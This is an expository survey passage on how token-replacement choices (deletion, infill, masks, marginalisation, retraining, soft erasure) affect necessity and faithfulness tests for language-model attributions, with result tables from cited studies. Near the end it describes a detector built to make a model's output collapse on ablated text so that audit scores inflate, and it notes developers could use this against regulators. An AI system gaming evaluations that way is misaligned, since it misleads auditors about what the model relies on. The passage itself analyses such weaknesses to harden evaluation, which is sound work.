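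In a test on attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the best constant did only 11.1 percent as much damage as zeros for the median component. It did 33.0 percent as much damage as the mean and 17.7 percent as much as a value taken from another prompt. These percentages are for internal components and may not carry over to input tokens, but they are a good reason not to assume that zero means "no information".

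The best constant can understate how much the model depends on a word. If most prompts in the task are about France, the constant may work like the word "France", and the drop will be small even if the model uses the word every time.

A hand-made counterfactual suits a comparison question, such as why the model answered "Paris" rather than "Berlin". It is harder to use with random control sets, because tokens such as "of" and "The" have no obvious counterparts. Li and Janson also point out that someone has to invent suitable pairs for every new task, and some tasks may have none.

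Automatic methods can write counterfactuals. In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) compared five such methods on a BERT classifier. Methods that used the classifier's internals to choose substitute words were effective at changing its output, while large language models wrote more natural texts that often left the output unchanged. A word chosen because it changes the output is no use in a necessity test, since the search has already guaranteed the change.

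### Deletion against retrieval infill

Basu and Chakraborty introduced *retrieval infill* to keep a text's length while destroying its content. They draw replacement tokens from other examples in the dataset, excluding a list of words that give away a label. In their film example, infill replaces the words around "gorgeous" and "seductive" to produce "gorgeous a seductive an". The pair's win rate is 92 percent with deletion and 68 percent with infill.

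They compared the two replacement methods on the seven decoder models and four English tasks from their main experiment. These are again sufficiency tests, so the replacement affects the four fifths of the text outside the selected set. The table shows attention's win rates on e-SNLI, which uses pairs of short sentences, and IMDB, which uses long film reviews.

| Model | e-SNLI, deletion | e-SNLI, infill | IMDB, deletion | IMDB, infill |
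|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.4 | 42.6 | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.2 | 74.0 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Mistral | 71.1 | 67.5 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek | 63.7 | 65.5 | 84.6 | 80.5 |
| LFM2 | 66.6 | 65.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, changing the replacement takes attention from beating most random sets to losing to most of them, while Qwen's result barely changes. Across all 28 combinations of model and task, changing the replacement moved five (18 percent) across the 55 percent threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. Three of the five changed modestly, from between 57 and 62 percent to between 51 and 54. The two large changes were for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI and for Llama 3.1 on IMDB, where the figure rose from 52.5 to 75.3 percent. Three combinations would cross a threshold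 of 50 percent, and six would cross one of 60 percent.

The two win rates were within 5 points of each other in 17 of the 28 combinations. On the three tasks with short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of 21 combinations. Averaged over all 21, its win rate was 4.6 points higher, or 2.7 points higher if Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI is excluded. So the choice of replacement often makes little difference but occasionally decides the result, and nobody has shown how to predict when it will.

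On IMDB, the direction reversed for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages the input severely, while infill keeps its natural length. That seems plausible for the two Llama models, whose win rates rose by more than 20 points, but win rates fell for GPT-2, DeepSeek and LFM2. A necessity test would leave four fifths of the review in place, so length should matter less.

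Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a disagreement as uncertainty. This is sensible, though agreement is weaker evidence than they suggest. They check it on cases they call genuinely faithful, such as Qwen on IMDB, but they base that description on the high win rates themselves.

#### Masking in GPT-2

Basu and Chakraborty also tried filler tokens with GPT-2 on 100 short film reviews. Attention's win rate was 59.8 percent with deletion, 12.9 percent with an unknown token and 13.4 percent with padding. The win rates for gradients were 52.8, 22.0 and 21.6 percent, respectively. They conclude that masking produces degenerate outputs in decoder models, and use only deletion and infill for the main comparison.

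The explanation may be specific to GPT-2, whose vocabulary has just one special token, which marks the end of a document. If both masks used it, that would explain why their results are so similar. It would also mean that the replacement wasn't blank, because with four fifths of the words replaced, GPT-2 would have received repeated signals that one document had ended and another was starting, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. The result is a good reason to check what a filler token means to the model, but not to reject padding for all decoders.

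#### Label words in the infill

Infill can bring back evidence that the test is supposed to remove. If a replacement for part of a positive review is "delightful", the probability of "positive" may stay high. Basu and Chakraborty checked how many such tokens their list of blocked words missed.

| Dataset | Tokens blocked | Tokens that got through | Estimated share of examples affected |
|---|---|---|---|
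| SST-2 | 49 | 25 word fragments | 0.20% |
| AG News | 0 | 18 whole words | 0.14% |
| e-SNLI | 13 | 9 prefixes | 0.06% |

The estimates are probably too low because they assume four draws per example from a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely tokens. Infill draws from real texts, where topic words are common, and most inputs need far more than four replacements. Using a coarser check on complete infilled texts, Basu and Chakraborty found label words in 3.7 percent of 490 examples, or about 18. The win rate in these examples differed by 3 points from the rest. The difference wasn't significant, but 18 examples are too few to rule out a substantial effect.

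### Why a ranking can survive when a verdict doesn't

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) got a more reassuring result in *Jacobian Scopes* when they changed the replacement. Their three attribution methods, called Scopes, use gradients to measure how strongly each token affects the target's logit, the whole output distribution or the model's confidence. They tested the Scopes on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to predict the last word of a story passage in one task and of an English translation from German in the other.

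Researchers replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zero embeddings and combined the drops in the correct word's log-probability into one score. They then repeated the experiment with padding tokens, which kept the text's length and stayed visible to the model. A Scope had the best average score, or tied for it, in all 12 combinations of model and task. On Llama and Qwen, the ranking relative to the older methods also held. The rows below, with signs reversed so that higher scores mean larger drops, include two Gemma results that fit less well.

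| Model and task | Replacement | Random tokens | Best older method | Best Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, story | Zero | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, story | Padding | 0.54 | 1.81 | 2.24 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | Zero | 0.41 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | Padding | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Zero | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Padding | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

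On Gemma-3 4B, Integrated Gradients was best when zero embeddings replaced the removed tokens, but not when padding did. Integrated Gradients also uses zero embeddings as its own baseline. On Gemma-3 1B, a Scope was best with both replacements, but its lead over random tokens shrank from 0.98 with zero embeddings to 0.19 with padding. Switching to padding on that model therefore removed most of the evidence that the selected tokens matter more than random ones, even though it didn't change the result of comparing attribution methods.

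The two papers can both be right because a new replacement can change the verdict on whether a set of tokens is necessary without changing the ranking of methods. The ranking stays the same if the replacement raises or lowers every method's drops by similar amounts, but the verdict depends on a fixed minimum drop and on the control sets. Suppose method A's set causes a drop of 0.35 with zero embeddings and 0.18 with padding, and method B's set causes drops of 0.25 and 0.10. A leads both times, but with a minimum of 0.20, both sets pass with zeros and fail with padding. Averages can also hide changes, because a method can keep its average lead over 1,000 passages while the result reverses on many of them.

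The replacements in *Jacobian Scopes*, zero and padding embeddings, are more alike than deletion and infill because both put the same filler in every gap and keep the text's length. The experiment also replaced at most a fifth of the tokens, whereas Basu and Chakraborty replaced four fifths. For both reasons, it made a milder change than theirs. Padding gave usable results on the Llama and Qwen models, which weakens Basu and Chakraborty's general case against masking.

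The choice between deleting and infilling tokens can also change how attribution methods rank. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention scored slightly higher than gradients with deletion (86.4 vs. 83.7) but much lower with infill (42.6 vs. 83.4).

### The case against fluent replacements

Input marginalisation seems to solve the problem of broken text. Kim and colleagues reported that it found important words better than leave-one-out with padding or unknown tokens as replacements. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) disputed this.

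Kim and colleagues used BERT both to compute the attribution scores and to replace words when testing those scores. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison with BERT-based classifiers and added leave-one-out by plain deletion. The table shows the average probability of the prediction as the test removes up to a fifth of the words, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Replacement in the test | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out by deletion |
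|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2 | BERT's suggestion | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI | BERT's suggestion | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores better than the other when the test replaces removed tokens the same way that method does. Pham and colleagues therefore used other evaluations, including retraining the classifier on altered text, and found no evidence that input marginalisation was better than deletion.

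Their other objection applies even if the infilling model is perfect. In "it is a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives the original word "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the average consists almost entirely of the unchanged sentence. If $p_0$ is the probability of the original word and $f(x)$ the classifier's original output, then

$$\text{drop} = \sum_{v \ne x_i} p(v \mid x_{-i})\,\big[f(x) - f(x_{-i}, v)\big] \le (1 - p_0)\, f(x)$$

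The drop for "stepping" can't exceed 0.021, however much the classifier relies on it. For "hot" in "hot air balloons", which BERT predicts with probability 0.9997, the limit is 0.0003. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer, the scores of words this predictable stayed near zero. If the test required a drop of at least 0.20, no word that BERT predicts with a probability above 0.80 could pass.

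This criticism of input marginalisation is convincing if the question is whether the model relies on a word. It is less convincing if the question is whether the word adds anything that the rest of the text doesn't already imply. Shilpika and colleagues interpret near-zero scores in this second way, and also measure how uncertain the model is about the token given its context. In their experiments with eight small models and seven prompts, most tokens with scores near zero were easy to guess from the rest of the text. When a token scores near zero but is hard to guess, the model does seem to ignore it. Reporting $p_0$ next to the drop would help separate these two cases.

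To make the infilling model less likely to restore "hot", the experimenter can remove the whole phrase "hot air balloons", so that the model can't infer the word from "air balloons". The experimenter can also block the model from returning the original word, though it may still return a synonym.

LIME normally deletes about half the words in each altered copy of a text, which leaves little grammar intact. When Pham and colleagues filled all the gaps with BERT's suggestions, LIME's scores improved consistently in evaluations that retrained the classifier, but not in those that measured agreement with human annotations. Fluent replacements may therefore help more when a test removes many words than when it removes one.

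### Matching the replacement to the question

The experimenter should choose the replacement and the minimum drop before running the test. If the replacements are random, the experimenter should draw several for each set of tokens, because a single draw might contain "not" or a label word. Repeating the test with a different kind of replacement is a useful check, and those results should be reported separately. Zero and padding embeddings are too similar to make a good pair for this check.

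| Question | Replacement method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Would the output be the same if the user had left these words out? | Deletion | Broken grammar or a new meaning |
| Does the output depend on what stands in these positions? | Padding token or zero embedding | Fillers that mean something to the model |
| Does the model need to read from these positions? | Blocked attention in every layer | Attention sinks |
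| Does it matter which country, name or number this is? | Mean embedding over words of that kind | An average that matches no real word |
| Does this exact word add anything the context doesn't imply? | Input marginalisation | Near-zero drops for predictable words |
| Does the output depend on these words when the text keeps its length but other content takes their place? | Retrieval infill, several draws | Label words and contrary evidence |
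| Why this answer rather than a named alternative? | Counterfactual word, with the logit difference | Part of the drop comes from the new word |

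## When ablated text is unlike anything the model was trained on

Most replacement methods turn ordinary text into text unlike anything in the model's training data, called an *out-of-distribution input*. If an experimenter replaces "France" with a mask token in "The capital of France is", the probability of "Paris" may fall because the evidence is gone or because the sentence is strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When a model does worse after losing the features that an explanation ranks highest, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from lost information and how much from the unfamiliar input.

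### What causes the drop in a single model

Hase and colleagues reject this form of the objection, arguing that the cause of the drop is unambiguous for a given trained model. The experimenter replaced some tokens and changed nothing else, so the replacement caused the drop. A model trained on masked sentences might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

Hase and colleagues also worry that the explanation conveys a different kind of information from what people expect. People who read that a word was important expect to learn how the model came to treat it as evidence. But the drop caused by ablating the word also depends on the model's output for the ablated text. If the training data contained nothing like that text, the output depends heavily on the designer's choices and on the random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of its training examples.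 Hase and colleagues call such an explanation *socially misaligned*, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask token turns every input into the same lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. Suppose two copies of this classifier, trained from different seeds, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. Masking the word then lowers the probability by 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second. If the test requires a drop of at least 0.20 to count a word as necessary, "superb" passes in the first copy and fails in the second, although both learned the same thing about it.

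Both arguments are right, but they concern different claims. Replacing "superb" with a mask token does lower this classifier's output by 0.45, even if the resulting input is strange. But that drop is weak evidence that the classifier learned to rely on "superb", which is the claim most people who run a necessity test want to make.

### Five replacement methods in BERT and RoBERTa

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens: mask tokens, blocked attention, zero embeddings, deletion and marginalisation. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from ten seeds on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random. Every method removed the same tokens, so the researchers took differences in accuracy as a sign of how far each method moved the input from the training data.

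Mask tokens and blocked attention lowered accuracy least. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2, and marginalisation was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

Accuracy measures strangeness only indirectly, and it is probably unfair to marginalisation, because a model that fills most of the gaps in a favourable review can produce a fluent, unfavourable one. The classifier then gives the wrong label because the new words support it, not because the text is unfamiliar. The comparison is fairer among the four methods that add no new words.

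Hase and colleagues also trained classifiers on ablated text by adding a second version of each training input, with the same label but most of its tokens removed at random. This raised accuracy on ablated inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

The training also changed comprehensiveness, shown here in percentage points for BERT.

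| Dataset | LIME, ordinary training | LIME, trained on ablated text | Integrated Gradients, ordinary training | Integrated Gradients, trained on ablated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 15.5 | 11.8 |

Nine of the ten scores fell, and LIME's score on BoolQ fell by about 30 percent. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs inflate the measure because they make it easier to find tokens whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

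That is probably part of the explanation, but the training may also have changed what the classifiers rely on. A classifier trained to predict the label from a fifth of the words learns to use whatever evidence is left, so it may depend less on any particular word. Comprehensiveness would then fall even if the original score contained no distortion. The experiment can't separate these two effects, so we can't attribute all of LIME's 15.8-point drop on BoolQ to distortion.

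### Why decoder models may need different advice

For models without this extra training, Hase and colleagues recommend replacing the ablated tokens with mask tokens or blocking attention to them. But mask tokens appeared throughout BERT's and RoBERTa's training, whereas a decoder model may have no mask token, or one that rarely appeared in its training.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) measured the difference on Gemma-2b, a small decoder model from Google. The researchers computed how unlikely each of 200 ordinary sentences from SST-2 was under the model and set a threshold that only the most unlikely 1 percent exceeded. They then replaced the 10 to 50 percent of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and calculated the percentage of altered sentences that exceeded the threshold. The table gives these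 percentages for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, which was not trained on the task itself. KernelSHAP, in the last column, fits a linear model to altered inputs much as LIME does.

| Replacement | Gradient norm | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Unknown token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Blocked attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
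| Rewriting by GPT-J | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| Rewriting by Pythia 1.4B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Mask tokens, one of the two mildest replacements for BERT, were among the strangest for Gemma. This fits the low win rates Basu and Chakraborty found with filler tokens in GPT-2. However, the likelihood measure penalizes fillers heavily because a model gives a very low probability to a token it almost never sees. A few mask tokens can therefore push a sentence over the threshold even if they barely affect the answer. The figures show that the inputs are strange to Gemma, but they don't measure how much this changes its predictions.

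With Gemma fine-tuned on the task, at most 2.3 percent of the altered sentences exceeded the threshold, whichever replacement was used. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models handle damaged text better. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning reduces the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect unusual text. The low percentage could therefore mean that this model no longer detects the damage.

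Their comparison of rankings favours the more reassuring explanation. All seven replacement methods produced similar rankings of the attribution methods for the fine-tuned model, but only the three rewriting models did so for the instruction-tuned one. Some similarity among those three was expected because they had the same kind of training. The differences among the other methods suggest that a necessity result from a fine-tuned classifier may not hold for a chat model that has only been prompted to do the same task.

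### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model so that damaged inputs are familiar to it. Their method, *RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR), takes every training and test example, removes the features that an attribution method ranks highest, trains a new model on the damaged data, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the attribution method has found information useful for the task.

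A retrained model can compensate for removed words by using others that the original model ignored. If "superb" is removed from every review, for example, the new model can learn to use "moving" instead. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) therefore applies ROAR recursively. After each round of retraining, it computes new attribution scores from the new model, so the next round can remove "moving" as well. The study repeated its experiments with five seeds and counted an attribution method as faithful only where accuracy fell below the level for random masking.

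Retraining can also leak the label, a problem that Rong and colleagues identified in 2022 and that *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes. If an attribution method tends to pick words near the start of favourable reviews and near the end of unfavourable ones, the retrained model can predict the label from the position of the gap. Its accuracy then stays high, which makes the attribution method look worse than it is.

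ROAR requires computing attribution scores for the whole dataset and training a new model for each combination of attribution method and amount removed. According to the 2021 study, this is feasible for a small recurrent network and RoBERTa but not for very slow attribution methods, and it would probably be difficult for larger models such as T5, which were hard to fine-tune at the time.

A more basic problem with using ROAR to test necessity is that the retrained model is no longer the one we wanted to explain, as Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. ROAR also gives one result for a whole dataset, so it can't show whether "superb" was necessary in a particular review.

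### Fine-tuning on ablated text

Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a single copy of the model on inputs with random tokens removed, up to a fixed share $\beta$ of each input. Random gaps don't reveal the label, and the same copy can serve for every attribution method. During the test, they never remove more than the copy has practised on. From a selected set of $s$ tokens in an input of $n$ tokens, they remove a random fraction

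$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0,\; \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the fraction that the experimenter would otherwise remove. Suppose an input has 100 tokens, the selected set has 40, $\alpha_0$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Half the selected set would be 20 tokens, but the limit is 10, so $\alpha$ is 0.25. The score is the average fall in accuracy over many such random removals.

Zheng and colleagues tested their measure, F-Fidelity, on progressively worse versions of an attribution method, which they made by adding more and more randomness to its scores. They therefore knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures did on images, time series and text. Without the correction, removal scores were sometimes higher for random explanations than for explanations that matched the known answer.

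The limit on removal is better suited to comparing attribution methods than to testing necessity. If a test removes ten of 40 selected tokens at random, "superb" and "moving" disappear together only about 6 percent of the time. If the classifier can rely on either word when the other is missing, most of these removals will not cause a large drop. The test can still remove a whole set of tokens if it fits within the limit, which is ten in this example.

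F-Fidelity also tests the fine-tuned copy, not the original model. One way around this is to deploy the copy, so that people use the same model that experimenters test. Hase and colleagues recommend their training on ablated text for this purpose, and *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does something similar with RoBERTa. It reports no loss of performance on any of its 16 datasets, and a statistical check confirmed that masked inputs had become in-distribution for the model. But someone has to plan for this before deployment, because an outside auditor can't add the training to a finished chat model without changing the model being audited.

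*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes such training one of two conditions for faithfulness. The first, *agreement*, is that attribution scores predict the effects of changing the input, within a stated tolerance. The second, *validity*, is that the model's training covered the kind of altered input that the attribution uses, so a large drop on unfamiliar text can't establish faithfulness. Validity is a reasonable condition for claims about what the model learned to use, but it is too strict for the claim that a particular replacement lowered a particular output, which anyone can verify by running the model.

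### Keeping the model and changing the text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh try to make the ablated text natural without changing the tested model. They fine-tuned three other decoder models, GPT-J and two sizes of Pythia, as editors. An editor receives a different label and a sentence with its top-ranked tokens masked, and fills the gaps with words that fit the new label. The procedure starts by masking the top 10 percent of tokens and adds 10 percent at a time until the prediction flips or half the tokens are masked. An attribution method does well if few tokens are enough to flip the prediction.

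For the fine-tuned Gemma on SST-2, with Pythia 1.4B as the editor, gradient norm needed 33.5 percent of the tokens on average to flip the prediction, and random choice needed 44.6 percent. The gap was much smaller for the instruction-tuned Gemma, where the best method, leave-one-out, needed 40.8 percent and random choice needed 44.8 percent. On AG News, a dataset of news topics, no method consistently beat random choice. A sentence whose prediction never flips counts as 50 percent, which makes the differences between methods look smaller.

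This approach tests the deployed model on mostly natural text. But the editor's instructions lead it to write evidence for another answer, so a flipped prediction shows that the model responds to new words in those positions, not that it needed the old ones. In a necessity test, the editor should fill the gaps without a target label and treat the control sets the same way. Like any infilling model, it can still restore or contradict the missing evidence.

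| Remedy | Model tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR and recursive ROAR | New models trained on damaged data | Repeated training, possible leaks and no result for a single input |
| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy | Can't remove a large selected set as a whole |
| Training on ablated text before deployment | The deployed model | Requires control of training and may change what the model relies on |
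| Natural replacements | The deployed model | Needs an editing model, whose words bring in new evidence |

### Soft erasure

Another approach is to damage every token in proportion to its score instead of removing a few completely. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, call this *soft erasure*. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ and $a_i$ its attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The altered embedding is

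$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of random zeros and ones, one for each coordinate of the embedding, and $\odot$ multiplies the embedding by this list coordinate by coordinate. Each entry is 1 with probability $q_i$. The soft version of comprehensiveness uses $q_i = 1 - a_i$, so tokens with higher scores lose more coordinates. In an embedding with 1,000 coordinates, a token with a score of 0.8 loses about 800 and one with a score of 0.1 loses about 100.

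Zhao and Aletras tested how often each measure ranks a real explanation above a random one, using BERT-type classifiers on four datasets. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9 percent of the time, compared with 39.4 percent for the normalised version of ordinary comprehensiveness. Ties may explain part of the second figure, because the normalised version sets all negative drops to zero. But 52.9 percent is still low for a measure meant to tell real explanations from random ones.

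The result also doesn't show that soft erasure produces familiar inputs. An embedding with four fifths of its coordinates at zero matches no word, and most training does little to prepare a model for it. Soft erasure also damages every token that has a positive score, so it can evaluate the scores as a whole but can't show that a particular set of words was necessary.

#### Equalising the amount retained

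Because the scores determine the amount of damage, an attribution method with higher scores damages more of the text than another method, even if both rank the tokens in the same order. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, studied this bias in a later version of soft erasure for decoder models. That version keeps or zeroes each token's whole embedding. It measures how far the output distribution moves and divides this by how far it moves when every token's embedding is zeroed. It has two measures, Soft-NC for comprehensiveness and Soft-NS for sufficiency.

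On long film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, the sufficiency test kept an average of 80 words with random scores, 18 with Integrated Gradients and 8 with Value Zeroing. The Soft-NS was higher for random scores (0.132) than for Integrated Gradients (0.089), but the test with random scores also kept more than four times as much text.

Huang and Chan's corrected measures, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, raise all of a method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average over the $m$ tokens equals a fixed target $\pi$:

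$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose method A gives four tokens scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, while method B gives them 0.90, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. Both methods rank the tokens the same way, but the uncorrected comprehensiveness test removes 1.16 tokens on average for A and 1.80 for B. With a target of 0.45, the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, which makes the two sets of scores identical. Huang and Chan repeat the measurement for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

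Researchers still use the uncorrected measures. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a Soft-NC of 10.3 for its own method on GPT-J in a test of long-range word associations, against 2.05 for the best of the older methods. Without knowing how many tokens each method removed on average, we can't tell how much of this fivefold lead comes from choosing better tokens.

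With the correction, random scores become hard to beat. Grad-ELLM, an attribution method that Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper, had the highest average π-Soft-NC on Llama, at 0.919. Random scores averaged 0.779, slightly more than attention's 0.768. Grad-ELLM ranked first because of BoolQ, where it scored 2.398. On the other four datasets it averaged 0.550, below attention's 0.567 and only modestly above the 0.502 for random scores.

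A score of 2.398 means that removing some of the tokens moved the output more than twice as far, on average, as removing all of them. Random attributions reached 1.888 on the same dataset. Partly erased passages may push Llama into unusual behaviour, or Llama's answer to an empty prompt may often be close to its original answer, so that the measure divides by a very small number. Either way, the score is a poor guide to how much evidence the tokens carried. Like KL divergence, the measure also counts movement in any direction, including towards the original answer.

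#### Fixed and recomputed attention

Huang and Chan ran their tests in two ways. In the main version, the model recomputes its attention weights for the ablated input, so zeroing one token can change the weights on all the others. In the second, they reuse the attention weights from the original input, so only the content of the tokens changes.

On BoolQ with Llama, fixing the attention lowered Grad-ELLM's score from 2.398 to 0.675 and the random score from 1.888 to 0.691. Grad-ELLM's average across datasets fell from first to seventh among nine methods, including random scores. Redirected attention therefore seems to account for much of the effect in the main version, although fixing the attention may also change the all-zero baseline that the measure divides by.

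A necessity test should normally recompute attention, because the deployed model does so for any text it receives. Fixed attention combines the attention pattern of one input with the content of another, which no real input would produce, so it is more useful as a follow-up. If a large drop disappears when attention is fixed, removing the word caused the drop mainly by redirecting attention. The word may have guided the model to the evidence, or its absence may have disrupted attention in general.

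### Whether control sets cancel the distortion

Ablating a control set damages the input too, so it's tempting to think that comparing it with the selected set removes the effect of the damage. As a simplification, we can divide the drop for any set $S$ into a part due to lost evidence, $E(S)$, and a part due to strangeness, $U(S)$. The difference between the selected set $r$ and a control set $c$ is then

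$$\big[E(r) - E(c)\big] + \big[U(r) - U(c)\big]$$

The second bracket is zero only if the selected and control sets distort the input equally. Suppose the selected set causes a drop of 0.40 and the control sets cause an average drop of 0.25. If the strangeness of the ablated text accounts for 0.20 of each drop, the entire difference of 0.15 comes from lost evidence. But if strangeness accounts for 0.33 of the selected drop and 0.20 of the control drop, lost evidence contributes only 0.02 to the difference.

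Deleting token sets of equal size can distort text by very different amounts. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh deleted the same shares of tokens from the same sentences, 19.9 percent of the resulting texts were out-of-distribution for Gemma when the tokens were selected by gradient norm, and 81.4 percent when they were selected by KernelSHAP. Matching sets on size therefore isn't enough to equalize distortion, although also matching them on word class and contiguity should remove some of the difference.

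The error can go in either direction. KernelSHAP did little better than random choice in the rewriting test on Gemma, so its sets may resemble random ones. If so, random control sets would distort these sentences far more than the sets chosen by gradient norm. That would make the comparison too strict, and a set of real evidence could fail it.

A decoder model makes it easy to check how unusual the ablated text is, because the run that measures the drop also gives the probability of each input token. From these, the experimenter can compare the likelihood of the text after removing the selected set and after removing each control set. If the selected set leaves much less likely text than almost every control, it makes sense to draw more controls and keep those that leave text of similar likelihood. This only partly corrects the problem, since two equally unlikely texts can still affect the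 answer differently.

Heavy distortion can also hide a real difference. If removing any five tokens lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to about 0.12, even the most important five can't lower it much further. Removing the selected tokens might lower it to 0.10, a drop of 0.80 compared with 0.78 for the controls. This small difference doesn't show that the selected tokens were unimportant, so the experimenter should repeat the test with a milder replacement or a smaller set.

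### Models that react to ablated text

Hsia and colleagues showed that a model's comprehensiveness can change greatly while its behaviour on ordinary text stays the same. They trained a BERT-based detector to recognise whether a text was complete, had its selected tokens removed or contained only those tokens, and they placed this detector in front of a classifier. For complete texts, the system returned the classifier's usual output. It set the probability of the original label to 0 if the selected tokens had been removed and to 1 if only those tokens remained.

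The selected set was the top 10 percent of tokens, and each attribution method had its own detector. On complete test inputs, the system gave the same predictions and explanations as before, but comprehensiveness rose sharply.

| Source of scores | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, with detector | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
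| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Even random scores, with a detector, did better than every real attribution method without one. (The published random results for BoolQ match those for film reviews in every column apart from the classifier's accuracy, so one set may be a copying error. The film-review result alone is enough for the point.)

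Control sets don't reliably expose this trick. A detector trained on attention's choices learns what a text looks like without the tokens that attention ranks highest, so it may treat texts with random gaps as complete. Removing the control sets will then cause much smaller drops than removing attention's set. If the detector instead responds to any gap, the drops will be similarly large for both.

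The inflated scores are literally accurate, because the system's output does collapse when the selected tokens are missing. Hase and colleagues gave this reply to the original objection. But the collapse depends on a rule for damaged text that the system doesn't use when it classifies a complete review.

Hsia and colleagues built this rule deliberately, and there is no reason to think ordinary models contain such a detector. An ordinary model could still respond to gaps in some arbitrary way that it never needed for complete text, and this would have a smaller effect of the same kind. Deliberate inflation is a concern when a developer knows that a regulator or customer will judge a model by its comprehensiveness score.

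Scoring explanations with a separate model doesn't fully solve the problem either. EVAL-X, which Hsia and colleagues also examined, uses an independent model trained on randomly masked text. It is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the label, for example by selecting a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones, but two simple encoding schemes still got the best possible scores. And because EVAL-X is a separate model, a good score may not reflect what the deployed model used.

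An auditor can make the trick harder by choosing the replacement method and set size after the developer hands over the model. A detector trained on texts with 10 percent of their tokens deleted may not recognise a text with 5 percent fluently replaced. If the selected set passes only under deletion, the model may be reacting to missing text.

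## Testing tokens behind generated answers and reasoning

A classifier outputs one label, but a chat model may write several pages of reasoning before its answer. To test which prompt tokens such a response depended on, the experimenter has to reduce the change in a long text to one number and decide whether to keep the model's original reasoning or have the model write it again.

### Scoring the original answer

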